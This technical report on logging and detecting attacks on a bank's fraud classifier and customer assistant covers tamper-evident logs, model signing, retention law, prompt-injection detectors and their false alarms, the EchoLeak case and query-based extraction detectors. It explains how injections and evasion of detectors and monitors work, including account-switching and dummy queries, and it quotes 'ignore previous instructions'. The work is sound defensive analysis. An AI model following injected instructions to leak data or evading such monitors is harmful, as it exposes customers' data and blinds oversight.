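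Guidance differs on whether to log inputs and outputs by default. CoSAI's baseline calls for logging them in all interactions, and Microsoft's example of a customer service chatbot does so. OpenTelemetry advises software makers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user turns this on, because the text may be sensitive and expensive to store. Recording the details of tool calls is also optional. A bank that installed such software and kept the default settings might learn that make_payment ran, but not who received the money. Buyers of a ready-made assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot have less choice, since the vendor decides which fields its audit records contain.

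For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the span. This suits the bank because many engineers can then use the metadata while few people can read the conversations. The conventions also let an application pass the content to its own upload code even when the monitoring system does not sample the span, so the bank can keep few spans for performance monitoring and still save every conversation.

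### The state of OpenTelemetry's conventions

Common field names let analysts search logs from several suppliers with one rule. OpenTelemetry's names for generative AI are used widely enough to be worth adopting, but they are still changing. According to Wang (2026), writing for the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry, the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 so that it could develop them on a separate schedule. They still had "Development" status, and the repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

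A renamed field can disable a detection rule without causing an error. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists the changes to OpenTelemetry's field names in each release from 1.37 to 1.41. In version 1.37, gen_ai.provider.name replaced gen_ai.system. A rule that searches for the old name will find nothing in new records, and an analyst may take the empty result to mean that there was no attack. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's register of field names, also lists gen_ai.prompt and gen_ai.completion, which held content that an investigator would want, as removed with no replacement at the time.

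To limit the disruption, OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing software not to switch versions by default. The bank should still write the version of the conventions into every record, translate old names when it loads records into the SIEM, and send a test request after each upgrade to check that its rules fire. Before the move, the conventions also lacked an agreed way to refer to separately stored content, so the bank would have had to define its own.

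### How a hash chain exposes changes to a log

An intruder who reaches the log server may delete or rewrite the records of the attack. A hash chain makes this tampering detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. The same file always gives the same number, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same number. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte number.

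1. The logging software takes a fixed starting value *h*₀ and joins the first record *r*₁ to it. It calculates the hash of the two together, *h*₁ = H(*h*₀ ‖ *r*₁), where ‖ means "joined to".
2. For every later record it calculates *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ) and stores the result. Each hash therefore depends on all the records before it.
3. At regular intervals, the software copies the newest hash to a system that the log's administrators can't alter.
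4. An investigator recalculates the chain from the stored records and compares it with those copies.

If someone changes record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. But an intruder who controls the log server can recalculate all of them and produce a new chain that looks consistent. Only the outside copies reveal this, and records written since the latest copy can still be changed without detection. If the bank sends out a copy every hour, an intruder could rewrite the records of up to about 42,000 requests, compared with about 700 if it sends one every minute. The hashes take up only 32 MB a day.

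The chain doesn't prove that the log is complete or true. If an intruder switches logging off, the chain will just have fewer records. If the intruder changes the logging software to write a false customer number, the chain will preserve the false number. The bank can look for missing records by comparing independent counts. Every payment the assistant makes should have a matching request record, and the token totals should roughly agree with the supplier's bill.

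### What a signature on a model proves

A digital signature protects a checkpoint on its way from the training system to the servers that use it. The training system calculates the checkpoint's hash, and a signing service signs the hash with a private key. Before a server loads the file, it recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one weight has changed.

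The bank can treat datasets the same way, by listing the hash of each day's batch in a manifest and signing the manifest. If a transaction is changed later, the hash of its batch will no longer match the one in the manifest. The bank connects the dataset to the classifier by signing a statement that contains the hashes of the manifest, the training code, the parent checkpoint and the new checkpoint.

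CoSAI has proposed introducing this in stages, as its parent organisation, OASIS Open, describes in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025). An organisation first signs its models so that it can detect unauthorised changes, then chains the signatures to record lineage. Finally, it adds attestations, which are structured statements about things such as how it built or tested a model, and uses software to enforce rules based on them. For instance, a server might reject any checkpoint that lacks an attestation that it passed a test.

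A signature lets a file's recipient detect changes, but only if the recipient checks the signature. It doesn't prevent anyone from changing the file, although the title of CoSAI's signing paper refers to building towards "tamper-proof" records.

A valid signature also proves less than people may assume:

- It doesn't prove that the training data was honest. If fraudsters' payments entered the dataset with honest labels before the bank signed it, the signature covers the poisoned examples too.
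- A model can carry a backdoor from training and still pass every signature check, because the file has not changed since the developer signed it.
- Thieves who steal the signing key, or take over the build system that uses it, can produce valid signatures. The LiteLLM attackers published their altered packages with stolen credentials, and a signing key stored beside those credentials would probably have gone with them.
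- An old checkpoint keeps its valid signature. An intruder could reinstall last year's classifier with all its known weaknesses, so the server should also check that the version is current.

The bank can't check a signature on the assistant's language model because it never receives the file. It can ask the supplier for a signed statement of the model version with each answer, but this shows only which version the supplier claims to have used.

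### Privacy limits on what the bank can keep

A six-month store of full records would contain 183 million requests, many about customers' debts, illnesses or divorces. Customers may also type passwords into the chat. A thief who copied the store would get all of this, so keeping full records to help investigate break-ins could make a later break-in much more harmful.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also restricts the store. Organisations may not keep personal data longer than they need it, and people have a right to have it erased in many circumstances. Exceptions apply, for example where another law requires the organisation to keep the data or the organisation needs it for a legal claim. The bank therefore has to be able to find an individual customer's conversations and either delete them or explain why it may keep them.

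Under a zero-retention contract, the supplier agrees not to keep prompts and answers after processing them. This protects customers if someone breaks into the supplier's systems, but a bank that signs such a contract needs better records of its own, because the supplier can't later provide a request that the bank failed to save.

Redaction removes sensitive details before storage. In the invoice example, however, removing all account numbers would remove the evidence that the payment went to the wrong one. The bank can instead replace each number with a code, always using the same code for the same number, so that an investigator can still see that the payee on the invoice and the payee in the payment differ. An ordinary hash is too weak because an eight-digit customer number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can hash them all within minutes. The code should depend on a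 secret key stored elsewhere. Redaction software also misses some sensitive details, such as a password in the middle of a sentence.

The bank can also keep different data for different periods. If it keeps full records for 30 days and then only metadata up to six months, the store levels off at about 750 GB instead of 3.7 TB. But a customer who checks a monthly statement may report a false payment more than 30 days after it was made, when the bank has deleted the content. Keeping content for 90 days would take about 1.9 TB and cover most such reports. The bank can keep the records of a suspected attack until the investigation ends, and lineage records for as long as it may have to explain the model's decisions.

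Sealed access means that the bank encrypts the content and lets nobody read it in daily work. Two people from different teams might have to approve each opening, with the reason and case number recorded in a separate log. This limits curious employees and slows down an intruder with one stolen password. Detectors can still scan each request before the software seals it. However, the approval procedure has to work at night too, or it will delay investigators during the most important hours.

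Encryption also eases a conflict between deletion and the hash chain. Deleting an old record would normally break the chain, just as tampering does. If the bank encrypts each customer's content with a separate key and calculates the chain from the encrypted text, it can destroy the customer's key instead. The content becomes unreadable, but the chain can still be verified. The bank would have to confirm that its regulator accepts this as erasure. The method also works imperfectly for documents about several people, since an invoice in one customer's file may name another.

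CoSAI recommends setting data retention goals when designing the system. This is sound advice because these goals affect where the software captures text, how it encrypts that text and which terms the supplier's contract includes, all of which are hard to change during an incident.

### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and supervise its operation. Under Article 19, providers (the organisations that develop a system or put their name on it) must keep these logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, who use the system in their work. Other laws, especially on personal data, can change the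 period. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed these duties but kept their core. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law regulates.

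Cuatrecasas explains that if at least one unit of a type and model is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling that type under the old conditions as long as its design stays the same. If the design changes significantly after that date, the full requirements apply.

The bank's two models may fall outside these duties. The Act's original list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A customer assistant that answers questions and makes payments isn't on the list either, although it could become high-risk if the bank let it assess loan applicants. Either way, the bank should not base its logging policy on the Act. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so a system could comply without saving the text of an injected instruction.

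Standards bodies are still drafting more detailed rules. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June 2026 that it had reached the final draft stage. A related European draft, prEN 18229-1, had reached the enquiry stage, at which national bodies comment on the text.

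The European draft is meant to support compliance with the Act. The German technical association VDE says it covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and what providers must tell deployers in the instructions. The draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for further help. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European adoption of that standard. If that date holds, organisations with stand-alone high-risk systems will have less than six months between publication and the start of their duties.

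## Detecting an attack in a single request

Once the bank records what its models read and do, it can use software to check each request for signs of an attack. This software, called a detector, usually gives the request a score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. The detector can block a request if it runs before the model acts. Running it afterwards avoids delaying customers, but the harm may already have happened. Either way, it will miss attacks visible only across many requests.

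### What detectors examine

The detectors that need the least computation measure statistics of the input. For the fraud classifier, they could measure how far a payment lies from those in the training data, since a crafted payment may combine an amount, time and merchant that honest customers rarely combine. For the assistant, they could count invisible characters or search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Invisible characters are a good signal because people seldom type them, although *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025) points out that an innocent user may paste them by accident.

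Matching phrases works less well. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) built a simple detector from keywords and text patterns. It caught 3.5 percent of attacks but flagged 23 percent of harmless prompts about security and related topics. Attackers can avoid such a detector by rewording their instructions, and a customer who asks the bank about a scam may well set it off by quoting the scammer.

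A separate classifier is a second model trained on examples of attacks and harmless inputs. It can recognise attacks whose wording no rule lists, but the bank has to run this extra model on every request. It may also learn to treat certain vocabulary as a sign of an attack. Shire and Kim's best classifier scored 0.988 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real, but it flagged 31 percent of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Raising the threshold helped little, because the classifier rated many of these prompts as almost certain attacks.

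The bank could instead ask a general language model whether a text contains an attack. This needs no training but requires a full model call, and the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tried four wordings with the same model. The model caught between 11 and 93 percent of indirect injections, and with the wording that caught the most, it also flagged 19 percent of harmless prompts.

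Other detectors read the model's activations, the numbers a neural network calculates on the way to its answer. A common type, the linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. This takes little extra computation when the model is processing the request anyway. *PIShield* (2025), for example, runs the request through a language model once, and the model doesn't have to write an answer. But the bank rents its assistant's model and can't read its activations. Fomin suggests running a smaller open model alongside it and reading that model's activations instead, which requires more computation.

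Probes can also learn to recognise features of the training data other than the attack itself. Fomin trained probes on 18 collections of prompts, some containing only attacks and some only harmless text, so a probe could do well by recognising the collection. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, one probe ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 99.6 percent of the time. On collections left out of training, this fell to 91.2 percent. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to add matched harmless examples to the training data. In tests on applications included in training, this cut the share of harmless but attack-like texts that were flagged from 98 percent to 11 percent.

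Ordinary code can check the model's outputs and tool calls, for example by comparing the account in a payment request with the account on the invoice, or by searching an answer for passwords. These checks run quickly, but someone has to write a rule for each kind of harm, and a payment check has to finish before the payment is made. For the fraud classifier, the bank could compare each score with a simpler model's score and investigate large disagreements, although one crafted payment may fool both models.

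Output checks fail when an attack and normal work produce the same action. *DriftNet* (2026) examines the whole series of actions an AI agent takes during a task. Some of its false alarms came from harmless browsing that led to unfamiliar web addresses, and others from routine maintenance such as cleaning up files. A check could also miss an attack that plants a fee schedule with the wrong account number, because the assistant would quote it in an ordinary answer.

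### Early results on evasion

Researchers studied detectors for image classifiers long before assistants were common. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting images altered slightly to fool a classifier, and got past all ten once they designed their attacks with the detector in mind. Several methods had seemed to work because their inventors tested them only on weak attacks or on simple images of handwritten digits. Speakers at a December 2018 workshop described the same pattern in later defences, according to the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019).

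In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), Tramèr gave a theoretical reason to be suspicious of detectors. He proved that a detector that reliably handles alterations up to a given size could be used to build a classifier that correctly classifies inputs with alterations up to half that size.

The proof assumes a way to measure the distance between two inputs. Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts an honest input *x* and gives it the correct class *y*. Suppose also that for every input within distance ε of *x*, it either rejects the input or answers *y*. One can then build a classifier that never has to reject anything:

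1. An attacker changes *x* into *x′*, moving it by at most ε/2.
2. The new classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of *x′* until it finds one that the detector accepts. The search always succeeds, because *x* itself lies in that region.
3. The accepted input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from *x*, so its class must be *y*. The new classifier returns *y*, which is correct.

The search would take far too long to build a classifier this way in practice, but the construction is useful for checking claims about detectors. Researchers have worked on robust classifiers for years with limited success, so anyone who announces a highly robust detector is implicitly claiming a breakthrough in robust classification too. Tramèr applied this check to published detectors and found that most of the claimed results implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

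The result covers detectors that must withstand every possible change within ε, so it does not rule out a detector that catches careless attackers. It also has little bearing on prompt injection, because there is no agreed distance within which a text keeps its meaning. Payments pose a similar problem, since a fraudster can change the merchant completely and still commit the same fraud.

### Why most alerts are false

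Suppose 100 of the assistant's 1,000,000 daily requests are attacks. A detector catches 95 percent of them and has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, meaning that it flags one harmless request in a thousand. It raises 95 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (999,900 × 0.001), so only about 8.7 percent of its alerts are real.

In general, if a share *p* of requests are attacks, *t* is the share of attacks caught and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

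*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Because *p* is so small, the result depends heavily on *f*. In the table, the detection rate is fixed at 95 percent and an analyst spends five minutes on each alert.

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% | 91 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 16 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% | 9 |

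About half the alerts would be real at a false positive rate near 0.01 percent. A bank with two analysts on the task could handle those alerts, but at a rate of 0.1 percent it would need eleven or twelve analysts.

The table also overstates the detector's performance, because a higher threshold misses more attacks. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on about 24,000 examples. Its best detector caught 94.8 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 1 percent, 65.3 percent at 0.1 percent, and 47.5 percent at 0.05 percent. At a rate of 0.05 percent, the bank would catch about 48 of its 100 attacks and still receive 500 false alerts. These detection rates may be slightly too high, because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the best earlier detector was Meta's PromptGuard, which caught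 9.4 percent of attacks.

A test of that size also can't confirm a false-alarm rate as low as 0.01 percent. The bank would need about 30,000 harmless requests with no false alarms to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below that. It has enough traffic for such a test, but someone has to check that the requests are harmless.

Published results often obscure the problem because they report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless example. AUROC does not depend on how rare attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2 percent of cases were attacks. At 0.1 percent, the calculated figure is about 250, and attacks on the bank are ten times rarer still.

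The bank can increase the share of alerts that are real by checking fewer requests. For defences against faked audio and video, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends checking only high-value decisions, so that attacks make up a larger share of what the software examines. Suppose 20,000 of the assistant's requests lead to a payment, and 80 of the 100 attacks are among them. With the original detector, the bank would get 76 true alerts and about 20 false ones, so 79 percent would be real. It would miss the 20 attacks that seek something other than money, such as customers' data. The false positive rate may also be higher on these requests, because invoices are full of instructions to pay.

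### Tests on realistic traffic

Detectors that work well on ordinary text can fail on the data an assistant handles. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested them on harmless tool outputs, the text an agent receives after looking something up or completing an action. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5 percent of web pages and 1.2 percent of emails, but 30 percent of the tool outputs in one benchmark and 67 percent in another. The flagged outputs included a routine password confirmation. In the first benchmark, the detector would have stopped 69 percent of tasks.

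Other detectors in the same comparison, including two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, flagged almost no harmless inputs. But a detector can do this simply by flagging very few inputs of any kind. In Fomin's tests, Prompt Guard 2 had a false positive rate of 0.4 percent but caught only 37 percent of indirect injections. The bank needs both the false positive rate and the detection rate, measured at the same threshold.

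*From Detection to Decision* (2026) compared several detectors on a mixture of benchmarks and found that they caught between 0.9 and 12.5 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 1 percent. It concludes that none was fit to block requests automatically on that mixture. Jacob and colleagues reported catching 94.8 percent at the same false positive rate, but they used different detectors and different data. They also trained their detectors on attacks built from the same four templates as many of the test attacks, though with different phrases. Because results differ this much between tests, the bank can't use a detector's published score to predict how well it will work on the bank's own traffic.

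The same problem occurs with email, which is similar to the bank's documents. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), a detector trained on two collections of attacks flagged 65 percent of harmless texts containing words typical of injections.

Retraining a detector on newly discovered attacks can increase its false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) studied attacks hidden in pop-ups on web pages. Against one agent, the attacks succeeded 91.5 percent of the time, and retraining the detector on them cut this to zero. But the detector's false alarm rate on pages with legitimate pop-ups rose from 1.1 to 38.9 percent. With another agent, it rose to 76.7 percent, apparently because the detector had learned to flag pop-ups in general.

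Most of these tests use harmless examples chosen for being difficult, so their false positive rates are higher than a bank would see on an average day. Most also use fixed attacks, but attackers who adapt to a detector usually defeat it, as Nasr and colleagues showed in October 2025 with twelve recent defences. The bank can measure its own false positive rate by running a detector on live traffic for a few weeks without letting it block anything, but it can't measure how well the detector will catch future attacks this way.

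### What would have revealed EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the software might retrieve the email, and the model would follow the instructions and put confidential information into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser would request that address automatically, without a click, sending the information to the attacker. Microsoft had a classifier to detect hidden instructions, but the researchers' email got past it. Microsoft fixed the fault and said it had affected no customers.

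Most conventional records of such an attack would look normal. An employee logs in, asks an ordinary question and gets an answer. The email log shows another message from outside the company, and the network log shows another image or page request.

The full record of the request would have revealed the attack. The retrieved passages would include an email from an outside sender, and the saved answer would contain a web address with internal text inside it. An output check could flag that combination even if the instructions in the email were worded in a way no classifier recognised. Metadata alone would not have included the address.

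### When a language model reads the alerts

To deal with a thousand false alerts a day, the bank might have a language model sort its alerts, but attackers could then target that model too. They can often choose some of the text in a security log, such as the username in a failed login. An alert about a suspicious invoice would quote the invoice, so the sorting model would read the same injected instruction as the assistant. If it followed the instruction, it might mark the alert as harmless and hide the attack from the analysts.

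In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026) built a prototype to study this risk. A language model read alerts from a SIEM and could block a network address, delete a file, stop a program or do nothing. Two layers of defence protected it. Fixed rules in the SIEM first looked for known phrases and overlong text, and language model checks then examined the alert and the model's response.

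The researchers planted 20 attacks in the log entries. The fixed rules caught 3, and the language model checks caught 18. Of the two that got through, one tried to misuse the system's tools and the other overrode the model's instructions. With only 20 attacks, the true detection rate of the language model checks could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent. The evaluation gives no false positive rate, so readers can't tell how many genuine alerts the checks would hold back. These results therefore only weakly support the paper's claim that the design "effectively dismantles" such attacks.

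The checks also rely on a language model reading the attacker's text, so they share the weakness they are meant to guard against. It would be safer to let the sorting model reorder analysts' alerts, but not close them or act on them. An injection could then delay an alert but not remove it.

The prototype records each injection it blocks in the SIEM, where an analyst can see it, and this practice is worth adopting. But its rules also cut or replace the suspicious text before the language model reads the alert, so the bank should keep an unaltered copy for investigators where the model can't read it.

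### Whether filtering is worth the effort

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone can fully filter out prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, makes the case by comparing it with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a name as a command.

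Language models have no such separation, because the bank's instructions and the text of an invoice reach the model as one text. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

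The argument for layering detectors is that they examine different evidence. Microsoft's security service for AI, as anas_hadidi describes it, raises alerts for injection attempts, hidden characters, passwords in answers, links to known phishing sites, and connections from suspicious software or anonymous networks. An injection that fools the text classifier may still produce an answer with a phishing link, which another detector could catch.

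Layered detectors help less when they miss the same attacks. If three detectors each miss 30 percent of attacks, 2.7 percent get past all three when the misses are independent, but 30 percent do when the misses are identical. Three text classifiers trained on similar data probably miss mostly the same attacks, so the bank would gain more by combining one of them with a check on payments. False alarms also add up. If each detector wrongly flags a different 0.1 percent of harmless requests, and any one detector can raise an alert, the bank gets about 3,000 false alerts a day.

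Filters may still be useful even though, as David C's argument shows, they can't guarantee safety. He also recommends monitoring for failed tool calls, which can be an early sign of an attack because attackers often need several attempts to get an injection right. But he emphasises limiting what the system can do more, using ordinary code that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. He quotes a rule that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. For example, a stranger who sends the bank's customer an invoice has no right to make payments from the customer's account, so the assistant shouldn't be able to make them after reading the invoice.

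For the bank, this could mean that the assistant only prepares a payment. Ordinary code then shows the customer the amount and the payee's account, and the customer confirms the payment in a part of the app that the model can't change. The bank could skip confirmation only for payments to payees the customer has already approved, up to €500 a day per customer. If the detector caught 65 of 100 attacks, each on a different customer, the other 35 could move at most €17,500 a day in total, all of it to payees those customers had already approved.

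Customers may still confirm a false invoice without reading it, and a payment limit doesn't stop the assistant from revealing private information or saving a planted instruction in its memory. The bank needs separate limits for those risks. For example, preventing the assistant from putting outside web addresses in its answers would have blocked the route that EchoLeak used.

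## Detecting patterns across many requests

A detector that judges each request alone will miss an attack whose requests each look harmless. Someone trying to find a payment that evades the bank's fraud classifier may send dozens of small payments that differ slightly in amount or merchant, and note which ones the bank declines. Someone copying the assistant's language model asks thousands of ordinary questions and saves the answers. A dishonest employee who wants to know whether a customer's records were in the training data may request scores for that customer's past payments, as fraud analysts do every day.

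To catch such attacks, a detector has to store earlier queries and compare new ones with them. Researchers call this stateful detection. They first developed it for image classifiers, so a bank would need to adapt the early methods somewhat.

### Comparing a query with the account's recent queries

An attacker who sees only a classifier's decisions can find the boundary between them by changing an input a little at a time. The attacker's queries are therefore much more alike than most users' queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used this to build a detector. It keeps a buffer of each account's recent queries and handles a new query *q* as follows:

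1. An encoder, which is a neural network trained to give similar images similar lists of numbers, turns *q* into a list *E*(*q*).
2. The detector finds the *k* queries in the buffer that are closest to *q* and calculates their mean distance from it, *d* = (1/*k*) Σ ‖*E*(*q*) − *E*(*q*ᵢ)‖.
3. If *d* is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack and clears the buffer. The operator can then ban the account.

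The encoder makes the detector harder to evade, because a slight rotation changes many of an image's pixels but should hardly change its encoding. It also saves memory, because the detector stores only the encoding, which is shorter than the 3,072 numbers that made up each test image. If each encoding took 1 kB, the bank would need 1 GB for a day's requests to the assistant.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 percent of the training images if they arrived in random order. The rate would probably be higher in real use, because a customer's queries tend to resemble each other more than randomly chosen images do. For example, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that such a detector may flag a series of stills from a security camera.

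The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the detector and disguised each query while still being able to work out the classifier's decision. They reported that the detector withstood these attacks. However, it can't detect someone who prepares the attack offline on a similar model.

An attacker can also evade the buffer by switching accounts. As *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains, the detector starts checking only once it has stored *k* queries, so an attacker who abandons each account at that point never triggers an alert. If *k* were 50 and the attack needed 10,000 queries, the attacker would need 200 accounts. Opening that many is much easier at a service that asks only for an email address than at a bank that checks its customers' identities.

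### Comparing fingerprints across all accounts

*Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that doesn't depend on accounts. The paper criticises the earlier design for clearing its buffer after each alert, so that most of an attack's queries go unflagged and a persistent attacker can continue from other accounts.

Blacklight gives each image a fingerprint made of hashes. It rounds the pixel values to remove very small changes, then hashes many short stretches of the image and keeps a selection of the results. Nearly identical images share many hashes, while unrelated images share almost none. Blacklight flags a query if it shares more than a set number of hashes with any earlier query from any account.

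Hashes make it practical to search everyone's queries. Comparing each of the bank's million daily requests directly with every earlier one that day would take about 500 billion comparisons. With 50 hashes per request, the software would need only 50 million lookups in an index. At 32 bytes each, the hashes would take up 1.6 GB a day.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that defences such as Blacklight cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as zero. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes later attacks that evade such defences by adjusting the size and direction of each change so that no two queries are similar enough to raise an alert. It also warns that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar, so a stricter threshold would flag more honest users.

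Fingerprints would work badly for card payments. Thousands of customers may pay the same subscription fee to the same merchant on the same day, and their fingerprints would match almost perfectly.

Boundary detection, which *Enhancing Stateful Detection* also describes, suits the fraud classifier better. It counts how often an account's queries fall close to the line between two decisions, where an attacker has to search. Suppose 2 percent of honest payments score close to the bank's fraud threshold. If payments are independent, about 6 in 10,000 customers will have at least four such payments among their last 20. The bank could review those accounts by hand. The real number would be higher, because a customer who regularly shops at an unusual merchant will get similar scores each time.

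### Testing whether the distances look natural

An attacker who wants to copy a model needs queries that cover everything it can do, so the queries may not resemble each other closely. *PRADA* (2018) proposes looking at the pattern of distances between queries instead of searching for similar ones. It assumes that the distances between an honest user's queries roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Early extraction attacks mixed real images with artificial ones made from them, which distorted the curve.

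PRADA measures the fit with the Shapiro-Wilk statistic. For *n* distances sorted from smallest to largest, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, with mean *x̄*, it is

*W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)² / Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²,

where the constants *a*ᵢ depend on how *n* values from a normal distribution would typically be spaced. *W* is close to 1 when the distances fit the bell curve, and the detector raises an alert when it falls below a chosen threshold. The operator has to keep earlier queries from each account to calculate the distances.

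An attacker can hide by adding dummy queries that restore the curve. In one test on a traffic-sign classifier, an attack with 6,680 useful queries needed 41,160 dummy queries to avoid detection. Across the models and attacks tested, hiding required roughly three to ten times as many dummy queries as useful ones. This makes extraction more expensive, especially if the operator charges for each query.

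Other attacks avoid the test without dummy queries. *D-ADD* (2025) shows that PRADA is insensitive to KnockoffNets, an attack that queries the model with ordinary images from an unrelated collection. PRADA also assumes that normal use produces a bell curve. This may not hold for the bank's assistant, because honest customers ask it many short questions about fees and a few long ones about mortgages.

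These tests do little to stop attackers from inferring private training data. Some attacks send many altered copies of one record, which a similarity detector might notice. Others need only one exact score for each record, which leaves no unusual sequence to detect. The bank would do better to log who requests scores for which customers, ask for a reason, and give most users only the decision to accept or decline.

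### Anthropic's account of distillation campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of extraction, saying they had collected answers from its Claude models to train their own. It counted over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

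A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning is unremarkable, but Anthropic says it received variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The traffic was also concentrated on a few abilities that are valuable for training, such as coding and tool use.

Anthropic connected the accounts using network addresses, shared payment methods, request metadata and coordinated timing. It says metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted MiniMax's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

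Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic published no logs, error rates or start and end dates for the campaigns. It also did not explain how it separated extraction from other traffic on the same accounts, which matters because one reseller's network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed the two. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and used the post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), China has rejected such accusations.

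In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made similar claims about six companies, including the three that Anthropic had accused. This makes it more likely that large-scale extraction took place, although the agencies may have relied partly on data from the American developers.

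### Why limits on single accounts are not enough

The 16 million exchanges come to about 670 per account, and a software developer could easily send that many honest requests in a few weeks. But the number per account varied widely. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, which is an average of at least 3,400 per account.

Later campaigns spread their requests differently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. It also says that Moonshot secretly sent its customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts in July to extract hidden reasoning, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers, from the company's models. Tom's Hardware's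 *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives the numbers for that campaign's busiest two days.

| Campaign, as reported by the developer | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, all exchanges | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
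| Moonshot, customer requests over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| Attempts on OpenAI's hidden reasoning, two days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

A limit on requests per account might have slowed the Alibaba campaign, but it would not have affected accounts that sent four requests each, or Moonshot's, which averaged fewer than six a day.

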